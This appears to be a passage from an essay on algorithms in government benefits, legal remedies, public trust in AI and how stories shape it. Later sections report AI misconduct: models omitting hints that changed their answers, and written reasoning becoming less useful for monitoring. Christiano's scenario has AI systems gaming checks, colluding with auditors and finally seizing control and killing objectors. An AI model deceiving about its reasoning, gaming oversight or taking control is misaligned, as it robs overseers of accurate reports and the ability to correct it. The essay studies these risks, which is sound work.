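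Judge B. Lynn Winmill described those records in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The department had started with 3,512 participants' records but could use only 733. Many of the others contained obvious errors, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The state argued that 733 records were statistically sufficient. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and the state's own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented. The department's staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of people, but the department had never checked the actual number. A manager testified that lawyers had advised against testing or improving the tool during the lawsuit.

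Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it violated due process, the constitutional requirement that a government use fair procedures before taking away something a person is entitled to. A good appeal process might have corrected the errors, but Idaho's did not. Managers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and people whose requests were refused did not learn why. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the state paid nobody specifically to help them appeal. The state also kept the assessors' scoring booklet out of hearings because a publisher owned the copyright, so participants could see their scores but could not show the hearing officer where they were wrong.

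Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce plans for improving and regularly testing the formula, which he did not ban. The plans also had to cover defining "health and safety", finding every participant a competent helper, and letting people use the booklet as evidence. Three months later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) confirmed a right to inspect and copy unredacted information about how the state set budgets. It did not address the booklet, which the earlier ruling had covered.

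The people who sued have kept their care. The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021) reports that the formula halved the budget of Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, and that his budget was then restored. But the state has struggled to replace the tool. According to the ACLU of Idaho, the state went back to court in 2023 to ask to withhold the manual for a different assessment, and a magistrate judge said that keeping it secret throughout an appeal "defies logic". In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. In late 2025, more than nine years after the ruling, the ACLU said Idaho still had no fair new system.

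### Arkansas: a formula adopted twice

Until the end of 2015, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person needed. From January 2016, nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm used the answers to sort people into 23 groups, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people contesting cuts to their hours. Each group had a standard number of hours. Under the new system, 47% of participants lost hours, including 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs, who went from 46 hours a week to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). When Tammy Dobbs protested that she could not manage on about four hours a day instead of eight, the assessor told her, "Sorry, that's what the computer is showing me."

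Jacobs sued, and in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled partly in her favor. It found that the state's letter had not properly explained the reduction, but it rejected her claim that the system had no ascertainable standards. The state therefore had to write better letters and could keep the formula.

Seven other people then sued in a state court over how Arkansas had made the rule. They argued that the public notice of the change had not revealed that a formula would replace nurses' judgement. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), they said the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%, and the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen agreed with them about the notice and barred the state from using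 the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

The department promptly readopted the formula under an emergency rule. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court reversed him 5–2. Meanwhile, officials had held five public hearings and issued a permanent rule, so Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Three months later the state switched to a different method.

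Later accounts overstate the victory. The Guardian writes that the system was "thrown out in 2018" but omits its return that October. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, in a 2026 comment piece on the United Arab Emirates' plans, say that a federal court called the system "wildly irrational". But The Guardian attributes those words to Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, and the federal court had rejected the claim about standards.

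The lawsuits still exposed problems beyond inadequate notice. During the litigation, De Liban's side discovered that the company implementing the tool had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people (The Markup, 2020). Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm. The court did not need either fact to decide whether the public notice was adequate, and a state that gave adequate notice of the same faulty formula would have won that case.

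Brant Fries, who designed the algorithm, defended it to The Guardian by saying it was never meant to calculate how much care people need. He said it divides the available money as equitably as possible, and added, "We're not saying that the size of the pie is correct." He has a fair point about who is responsible for underfunding. An honest letter to Dobbs would have told her that the formula compared her need with other people's and that the legislature had limited the total. But a version that leaves out cerebral palsy doesn't divide the money fairly.

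In 2016, a court in West Virginia blocked cuts based on a company's secret budget formula, but in 2018 it allowed a revised system that had discernible standards and a way to challenge errors, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Michael T. v. Bowling*.

### Secret risk models and source code in Europe

The Dutch case over System Risk Indication (SyRI) challenged a whole law. The government used SyRI, which was separate from the childcare benefits model, to combine data from different agencies and look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, according to the court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*.

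The judges weighed the benefit of catching fraud against the intrusion into people's lives and found no fair balance. They called the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (quoted in Bouter, 2020). The court could not check the government's account of SyRI because the government had not disclosed the risk model. In Idaho, by contrast, the plaintiffs had shown the judge specific faults. The Hague court treated the inability to look for faults as a reason to strike down the law.

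Sources differ on what the court ordered. The American Society of International Law says the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, while the headnote in Dommering (2020), in *NJ 2020/386*, records a declaration that the law was not binding. The practical effect was much the same, since SyRI had no other legal basis and the government did not appeal. Bouter nevertheless calls the victory a sham, and he has a point, because the court rejected one law and not fraud profiling in general.

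In Spain, software called BOSCO checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. The foundation Civio found that it was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two courts upheld the refusal. In September 2025 the Spanish Supreme Court overruled them and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code, ruling that the public has a right to information about how the state makes such decisions.

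This remedy suits BOSCO well because the program applies fixed rules, unlike a large learned model, so a programmer can compare its code with the law. The code doesn't show why BOSCO refused a particular pensioner, but Civio can check it for mistakes on behalf of everyone they affect, which she could hardly do alone.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

European law also gives individuals a right to reasons. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract was worth €10 a month, according to the Maltese data regulator, IDPC. Credit scoring is not a state function, but the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies to public agencies.

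The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation of an automated credit decision must enable the customer to understand and challenge it (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. For instance, if she learned that a longer record at the same address would have given her an adequate score, she could check whether the company had her address history right.

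A company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). In Idaho, the state asserted secrecy on its own authority, and participants had to sue to overcome that claim.

The GDPR right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone or effectively determines, which leaves a gap when an official decides with the help of a score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover many of those cases. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful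 explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits, assessing asylum claims and scoring students' exams. Article 86 excludes systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity. It also does not give people a right to have a decision changed, so someone who receives a clear explanation of a bad decision still needs a separate way to appeal it.

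The right in Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed its rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Since the right applies only to high-risk systems, people will probably have to wait until then to rely on it.

### Whether explanations should raise trust

An agency can make people trust a system more without improving it, and real improvements can go unnoticed. A remedy that addressed both the system and public trust would make people trust sound decisions more and faulty ones less. An honest Robodebt letter, for example, would rightly have reduced trust in the scheme.

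The experiments mostly measure whether explanations raise trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's 2023 study, *Explaining why the computer says no*, used two hypothetical cases, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. It varied whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether the person received reasons. Reasons had the larger effect, and some of the added trust extended to the official who used the algorithm. The effects were not consistent across the two cases, so an agency can't assume that what reassures visa applicants will reassure people it suspects of fraud.

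Participants in such studies cannot check whether the reasons are true, so the results show how persuasive an explanation is. In a small 2019 laboratory study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, thirty people used an app that recommended meals, and some of them received explanations that contained no information. They trusted the app about as much as people who received real explanations did. Each group had about ten people, so this is only suggestive, and a claimant who has lost her income would probably read an explanation more carefully than someone choosing a meal. Still, a rise in trust alone is poor evidence that an explanation was good.

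Researchers could put a mistake, such as the wrong number of children, into half of the decisions and test whether explanations help people find it. An explanation that helps claimants catch errors would be worth giving even if it made the agency less popular.

### Canada's public register

People can't ask for reasons if they don't know that software was involved. The Guardian reports that in Arkansas, an algorithm's role in the cuts became clear only when De Liban began to investigate them. A public register of a government's AI systems should make this easier to discover.

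Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, which belong to 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Public servants are the intended users of 86% of the systems. About 44% were still in development and 39% were in use. Almost a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system uses.

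Das and colleagues looked for the information a reader would need to hold someone responsible. The entries describe a system's technical abilities and expected savings fairly well, but they seldom explain how staff learn to interpret its output, when an official may depart from that output, or how often it is wrong. Some entries openly describe a system as a pilot. Others contain vague assurances of reliability. An entry on checking identity documents, for example, says the software works "when certain criteria are met". Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability".

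The border agency's name-matching tool helps to flag high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. A traveller whom officers keep stopping could learn from the register that the tool exists, which is a real gain, but not whether it had matched her name with somebody else's or whom to ask to correct it.

Das and colleagues studied the register's text, not the systems themselves, so an agency may train its staff well and not mention it. They also did not ask the public whether the register had changed their trust. Most people will presumably never read the register. It is more likely to help a journalist or lawyer who already suspects a problem, and who would find an error rate and the address of an appeals office more useful than a description of the technology.

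### Whether human reviewers can correct the system

Governments often answer concerns about automation by promising that a person will check the result. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article and argued that people are generally bad at this task, because they defer to wrong advice and override right advice. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system, and leaves the reviewer in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over.

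Giving reviewers explanations does not reliably help. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

There is also evidence that human reviewers can help correct a system's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form an opinion without the score.

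Idaho also once had effective human review. Before the state abolished it, people could ask an official to reconsider the budget the tool had set, and 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. That rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers simply approve what the computer produces. It doesn't show that 62% of all budgets were too low, because people with inadequate budgets had the most reason to ask and some officials may have been generous.

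The reviewers in Allegheny County and Idaho had their own information and the authority to act on it, but the Dutch officials who checked childcare claims had only the authority. Green's criticism is strongest where an agency adds a reviewer at the end of a process and gives her only the system's output.

Idaho also supports a different part of Green's argument. The review worked, but it cost money and the state removed it. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. An agency could gather some of that evidence cheaply by adding 100 files with known mistakes to its reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers catch only 15, the agency should not tell the public that a person checks every decision.

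### What appeals reveal, and whom they miss

Published reversal rates alone don't prove that a system is bad. According to KFF, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of prior approval refusals by private Medicare Advantage plans in 2023, and won about 82% of those appeals at least in part. The figures don't separate refusals that involved software from the rest.

If an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, then at those rates about 117 people appeal and 96 of them win, while 883 never appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of wrong refusals among the 883 is probably lower than the 82% of appeals that succeed. Even if it were only a quarter, about 220 wrong refusals would go uncorrected, more than twice the number reversed on appeal. An appeal may also succeed because a doctor supplied a missing record, in which case the first decision was reasonable given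 what the insurer had.

An agency that wants to know its error rate has to check a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged. Idaho's department relied on complaints instead, and its manager admitted that this was not "a real good process".

Appealing can also be dangerous. In Arkansas, people were supposed to keep their existing care while they appealed. Legal Aid of Arkansas told the state's Department of Human Services at least 18 times between 2016 and 2019 that it routinely failed to continue that care, according to the group's *Three Disabled Arkansans Obtain Historic Settlement and Program Improvements* (2023). Someone who needs help to get out of bed can't easily wait months for a hearing without that care. In December 2022 a federal appeals court let three recipients sue the responsible officials personally, and the following year the department settled for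 $460,000 and promised changes, according to Legal Aid's *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

Continuing a person's care during an appeal costs the state money when the appeal fails. It also removes the state's incentive to delay, and it protects even people who have no opinion about the algorithm. It may do little for trust, because recipients would notice only that nothing had happened to them. Regular testing may do little for trust for the same reason, as may correcting an error for everyone once a single appeal has exposed it. Robodebt's tribunal rulings did not lead to such a general correction.

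An appeal also needs someone with the power to change the result. Idaho's hearing officers could send a case back to the manager who had decided it but could not raise the budget, so a claimant who persuaded one of these independent officials that the formula was wrong might still have to persuade the department.

### When a stated reason is not the real one

Every remedy that relies on reasons assumes that the stated reasons produced the decision. An ordinary program can meet that condition. If its rule refuses anyone with savings above £16,000, a letter citing the applicant's savings of £17,000 gives the actual cause.

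A language model can write a better letter and still get the cause wrong. If it is asked why it recommended refusing a work permit, its answer might be that the applicant had not proved his income. That answer would read equally well whether the missing proof tipped the decision or the model reacted to his nationality and then produced the kind of reason that usually appears in such letters.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases in which a model had changed its answer to match the hint. Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages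 are out of date.

Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. AI companies monitor it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, and a model that needs many steps to solve a problem may have to write some of them down. In July 2025, researchers from several companies and universities called this opportunity for monitoring fragile because changes in training could remove it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less useful for monitoring. A government planning to keep such text as its record of the reasons for a decision would have to consider that later records might be less informative if the supplier upgrades the model.

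Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal states directly. In one of Anthropic's examples from 2025, a model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the standard school method. An auditor would want to discover this kind of contradiction between a model's explanation and the internal evidence. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and this work does not yet produce reasons that a benefits office could put in a letter.

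An agency can test a model's behaviour without relying on the model's own explanations by rerunning a case with only the nationality changed, as the Dutch tax office could have done. Since a language model may answer differently each time, the agency would have to run both versions repeatedly and compare the refusal rates. The EU court suggested a similar kind of explanation in the Austrian case. This method finds only the influences that someone thinks to test.

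Decisions such as benefit payments would often be safer if a written rule determined the result and the language model only put it into plain words in a letter. An official or a court could then compare the letter with the rule. This would make a bad rule easier to find, though it would not prevent one, as Robodebt showed.

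## Whether the stories shape the distrust

If people distrust government AI systems because of films, better official letters and easier appeals will do little to reassure them. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, calls for more varied portrayals of AI in popular culture "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology" in *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018).

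Blaming science fiction for the distrust suits anyone who wants to build these systems, because it lets them dismiss objections as confusion with fiction. The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger called this the "sci-fi alibi" in a 2010 article on how people use science fiction to explain away public concern about risk. The explanation could still be true, even though it is convenient for them.

To test whether stories shape distrust, researchers could show randomly chosen people a film about a hostile machine, show others an equally gripping film about something else, and ask both groups weeks later whether they would trust a benefits office that used AI. There seem to be no such experiments on government AI. Surveys that ask people what they watch are easier to run but show only correlations. People who already distrust machines may choose films that match their views, while people who love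 technology may watch any science fiction.

Even a good experiment could miss the effect of these stories on distrust. Nearly everybody in a rich country has already absorbed some of them, including people in the comparison group. Watching one more film might not change participants' views, even if earlier films had changed them a great deal.

### What the British public had heard, and what it feared

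The longer report behind the announcement, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, says that exaggerated fears can affect public confidence, but it doesn't test this. It summarises discussions among more than 150 experts at four workshops in 2017 and 2018, and says it is not a systematic review. Participants at one workshop heard about an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which losing control was a recurring theme of films about AI. Members of the public had raised the same worry in earlier discussions with the society. They may have learned it from films, or they and the screenwriters may have noticed the same thing about machines.

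For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. They described four hopeful and four frightening prospects for AI to everyone who had heard of it. They asked these respondents whether they had come across each prospect in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it, and whether they thought it would come true.

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
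|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
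| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The third row, which is roughly the plot of *The Terminator*, worried fewer people than the prospect of being replaced. People can evidently dislike a possible future without knowing a story about it. In the fifth row, only 20% had heard that people might come to prefer AI company, yet 51% were concerned about it, so at least 31% were worried by an idea they did not remember hearing before.

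The survey provides little direct evidence about fiction. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned a film, a series or fiction in general, which the researchers consider too few to support a conclusion. The question also wasn't about influences, so someone whose idea of AI came entirely from films could have answered without mentioning any. A quarter of the answers mentioned robots, but people could have got that idea from factories as easily as from films.

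About 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, and this feeling was unrelated to which of the eight prospects they had heard of. Many said this was because companies and politicians don't listen. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" The activists who put cones on San Francisco's driverless taxis had much the same complaint, which is about how real institutions behave.

### Killer robots and other experiments

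In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on public opinion of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaring the public with images from films. Young and Carpenter explain in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about the weapons and about which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Only some of them saw the phrase "killer robots". Young and Carpenter asked half the sample about films first, so that these people would have films in mind when judging the weapons.

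Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole, and this is causal evidence. Carpenter had found the same for the phrase in an earlier poll and concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, though this is only a correlation. Their opposition was stronger still when they were asked about the films first, which suggests that reminding keen viewers of the films hardened their views. It doesn't show that the films made them opponents in the first place.

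The experiment can't rule out a slower influence on everyone else, because asking someone whether they have seen *The Terminator* is much less exposure than 30 years of watching such films. Weapons are also an unusual case, because people have an obvious reason to fear a machine that kills, whatever films they watch.

For AI in general, however, Paul Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that Americans who consumed more science fiction were more supportive of the technology. The genre, which includes both helpful and murderous machines, may attract people who like machines, or it may make even frightening ones seem exciting.

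Markus Appel and colleagues came closer to the ideal test by showing people a full-length film. People who saw a film with a humanoid robot in a main role understood such robots more clearly afterward than people who saw a control film. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that would otherwise be disconcerting. If so, a film can make a machine seem less strange, but people who understand a robot better may not be more willing to trust a tax office that uses AI.

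Experiments on political fiction address that question more directly. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The researchers found no evidence that the stories reduced political trust. These dystopias usually have human tyrants, so stories with machine rulers might work differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that gloomy stories make citizens distrustful.

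### Borrowing a plot without believing it

The most recent detailed evidence comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), an interview study of 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed half of the students in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what the student expected to happen.

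Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student thought *The Terminator* had influenced him, although he had never seen it. Participants had ready-made plots for bad futures, but the good futures they described were mostly vague or resembled the present with improved devices, such as vacuum cleaners. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap".

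Few of the students believed the plots. They typically thought films exaggerate a real problem and put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI in reaction. These students seem to have used fiction as a quick way to describe a fear, but fiction may not have caused it.

The interviews can't establish what caused anyone's opinion, and their subject encouraged talk of films. Students asked to imagine life in 50 or 100 years had to draw on something other than personal experience. They might not have mentioned films at all if asked about a benefit letter from last month. The later students relied less on science fiction and talked more about misinformation, jobs and the fairness of automated decisions. Their use of tools such as ChatGPT probably explains much of the change, although they were also different people from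 the earlier students.

Vicsek and Pinter also describe the danger that people may dismiss a real problem because it sounds like a film, which is the opposite of the Royal Society's worry. A British postmaster who said in 2005 that her debts were a computer error could easily have been dismissed for that reason.

### Countries with friendlier machines

The Royal Society's announcement contrasts Western stories about figures like the Terminator with Japanese stories in which machines are more often friends or tools. Its example is Doraemon, a robot cat. If stories shape trust, Japanese people should be more willing than British people to let their government use AI.

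Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, surveyed both countries and found more support in Japan, but also more caution. In both countries, support was higher among people who trusted the government more.

The survey doesn't show whether Doraemon accounts for the difference, because the researchers did not examine exposure to fiction as an explanation. Pickering and colleagues instead mention Japan's ageing population and shortage of workers, which create an obvious need for automation, and the fairly high trust its bureaucracy has historically enjoyed. Earlier Japanese surveys also found considerable anxiety about lost jobs and misused data, so growing up with Doraemon apparently did not prevent these worries.

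Comparing Britain and Japan gives only weak evidence that stories shape distrust, because the countries differ in many other ways. Attitudes could also influence the stories, if Japanese writers invent friendly robots because their readers already like them. The contrast between the two countries' stories is also overstated, since Japan produced *Ghost in the Shell*, in which a government's secret program becomes conscious and turns against its makers. Researchers would learn more from one country where the same television programme reached different regions in different years, because they could compare people under the same government who did and did not grow up with it.

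### Christiano's story about good results

Stories also influence AI researchers, some of whom write their own. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), the safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a society that handles AI competently and still loses control of it. *Outer alignment* means training a system to pursue the goal people really want. The systems in the story learn to make things look good on every available check, which is close to what people want but not the same.

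The story begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories and shipping, design new machines and choose investments. Their designs soon become too complicated for people to assess, so people judge them by results, such as whether products sell or cities survive simulated wars. Some early failures are obvious. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages that would have revealed the loss.

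People respond sensibly by penalising any system whose good results later prove false, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. Each repair works, but it also rewards the systems for ensuring that no check ever finds a problem. A clean check means there is no problem only as long as people can verify the checks themselves. Eventually machines build the sensors, keep the records and maintain the regulations, while people live in beautiful new homes and are happier by every measure they have.

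In Christiano's story, some people remain frightened but can't show that they are right. If they train an auditor to be sceptical, it always reports a danger that it can't explain to them: "Eventually we can't tell real scary stories from bogus scary stories." A country could shut its machines down, but doing so alone would leave it unable to defend itself. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centres, supply themselves with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

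In Forster's "The Machine Stops", people get used to the many warnings they receive. The people in Christiano's story instead fix every fault they can see. Their mistake is harder to avoid because each safeguard is reasonable when they add it, and the danger comes from depending on all the safeguards together.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss of control that could happen without a final seizure of power or a deceptive AI system. The researchers argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's cooperation. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of that work, citizens may keep their votes but lose much of their power to make rulers listen. Losing influence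 in one area also weakens people in others, for example when companies that employ almost nobody use their wealth to influence the law.

The two accounts imply different remedies. A way to inspect machines without relying on other machines might save the society Christiano describes. The citizens Kulveit and colleagues describe might understand every system perfectly and still be unable to change what it does, so they would need to keep some power that does not come from their labour.

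States that live on oil and depend little on taxing their citizens offer a partial test of the argument about governments. Many of them are unresponsive, as we would expect if the argument were right. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions can therefore survive for decades after a government's need for tax has weakened, although Norway still needs its people as workers and officials.

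### Whether such scenarios mislead governments

*AI as Social Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, objects to much of this style of thinking. It traces current debates to 1990s science fiction, especially the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea of the "Singularity", a moment when machines rapidly become far more intelligent than people. It mainly criticizes speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly everything. The essay says this genre is liable to "confuse smart people and lead them astray", and recommends studying how real AI interacts with real bureaucracies and markets.

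The essay's most striking example concerns DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American federal bureaucracy. One of the authors asked somebody close to the project whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway.

A single conversation with an unnamed person is weak evidence, and the essay grants that the cuts had many causes. The story that misled this person was also a hopeful one. Christiano's story would have suggested keeping the experts, because the society in it gets into trouble when nobody can check the machines' work.

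The essay also contains a real case of the failure that Christiano imagines. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the size of harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. This precedent makes Christiano's central idea more credible. But officials made the numbers look good without AI, so the idea depends less on superhuman machines than his ending suggests.

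Christiano modestly presents his story as one in a series of gradually improving attempts to work out what he expects, and he wants to keep examining the parts that don't make sense. He says the story's alignment problem is harder than he expects and its society more competent. He also lists assumptions the result depends on. For example, if the transition took much longer than the roughly three years he has in mind, people would have more time to solve the problems. Used this way, a scenario is a way to find weak points, even if it doesn't predict what will happen.

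Readers can easily overlook those qualifications, because detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. A plot with five steps, each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, has about a 33% chance of happening in full. But other plots could lead to the same failure, so the failure isn't necessarily unlikely just because one plot is.

Christiano faces a harder problem, because his story predicts good news until almost the end. Susan Calvin's theory in "The Evitable Conflict" had the same defect, since prosperity could never prove her wrong. The early part of Christiano's story is easier to test. A government could take a random sample of automated warehouse reports and send inspectors to count the same goods by hand. If the reports regularly looked better than what the inspectors found, the government would have reason to worry about the rest of the story. If the reports kept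 matching the hand counts, that would count against the story at that stage, provided the inspectors chose the warehouses themselves.
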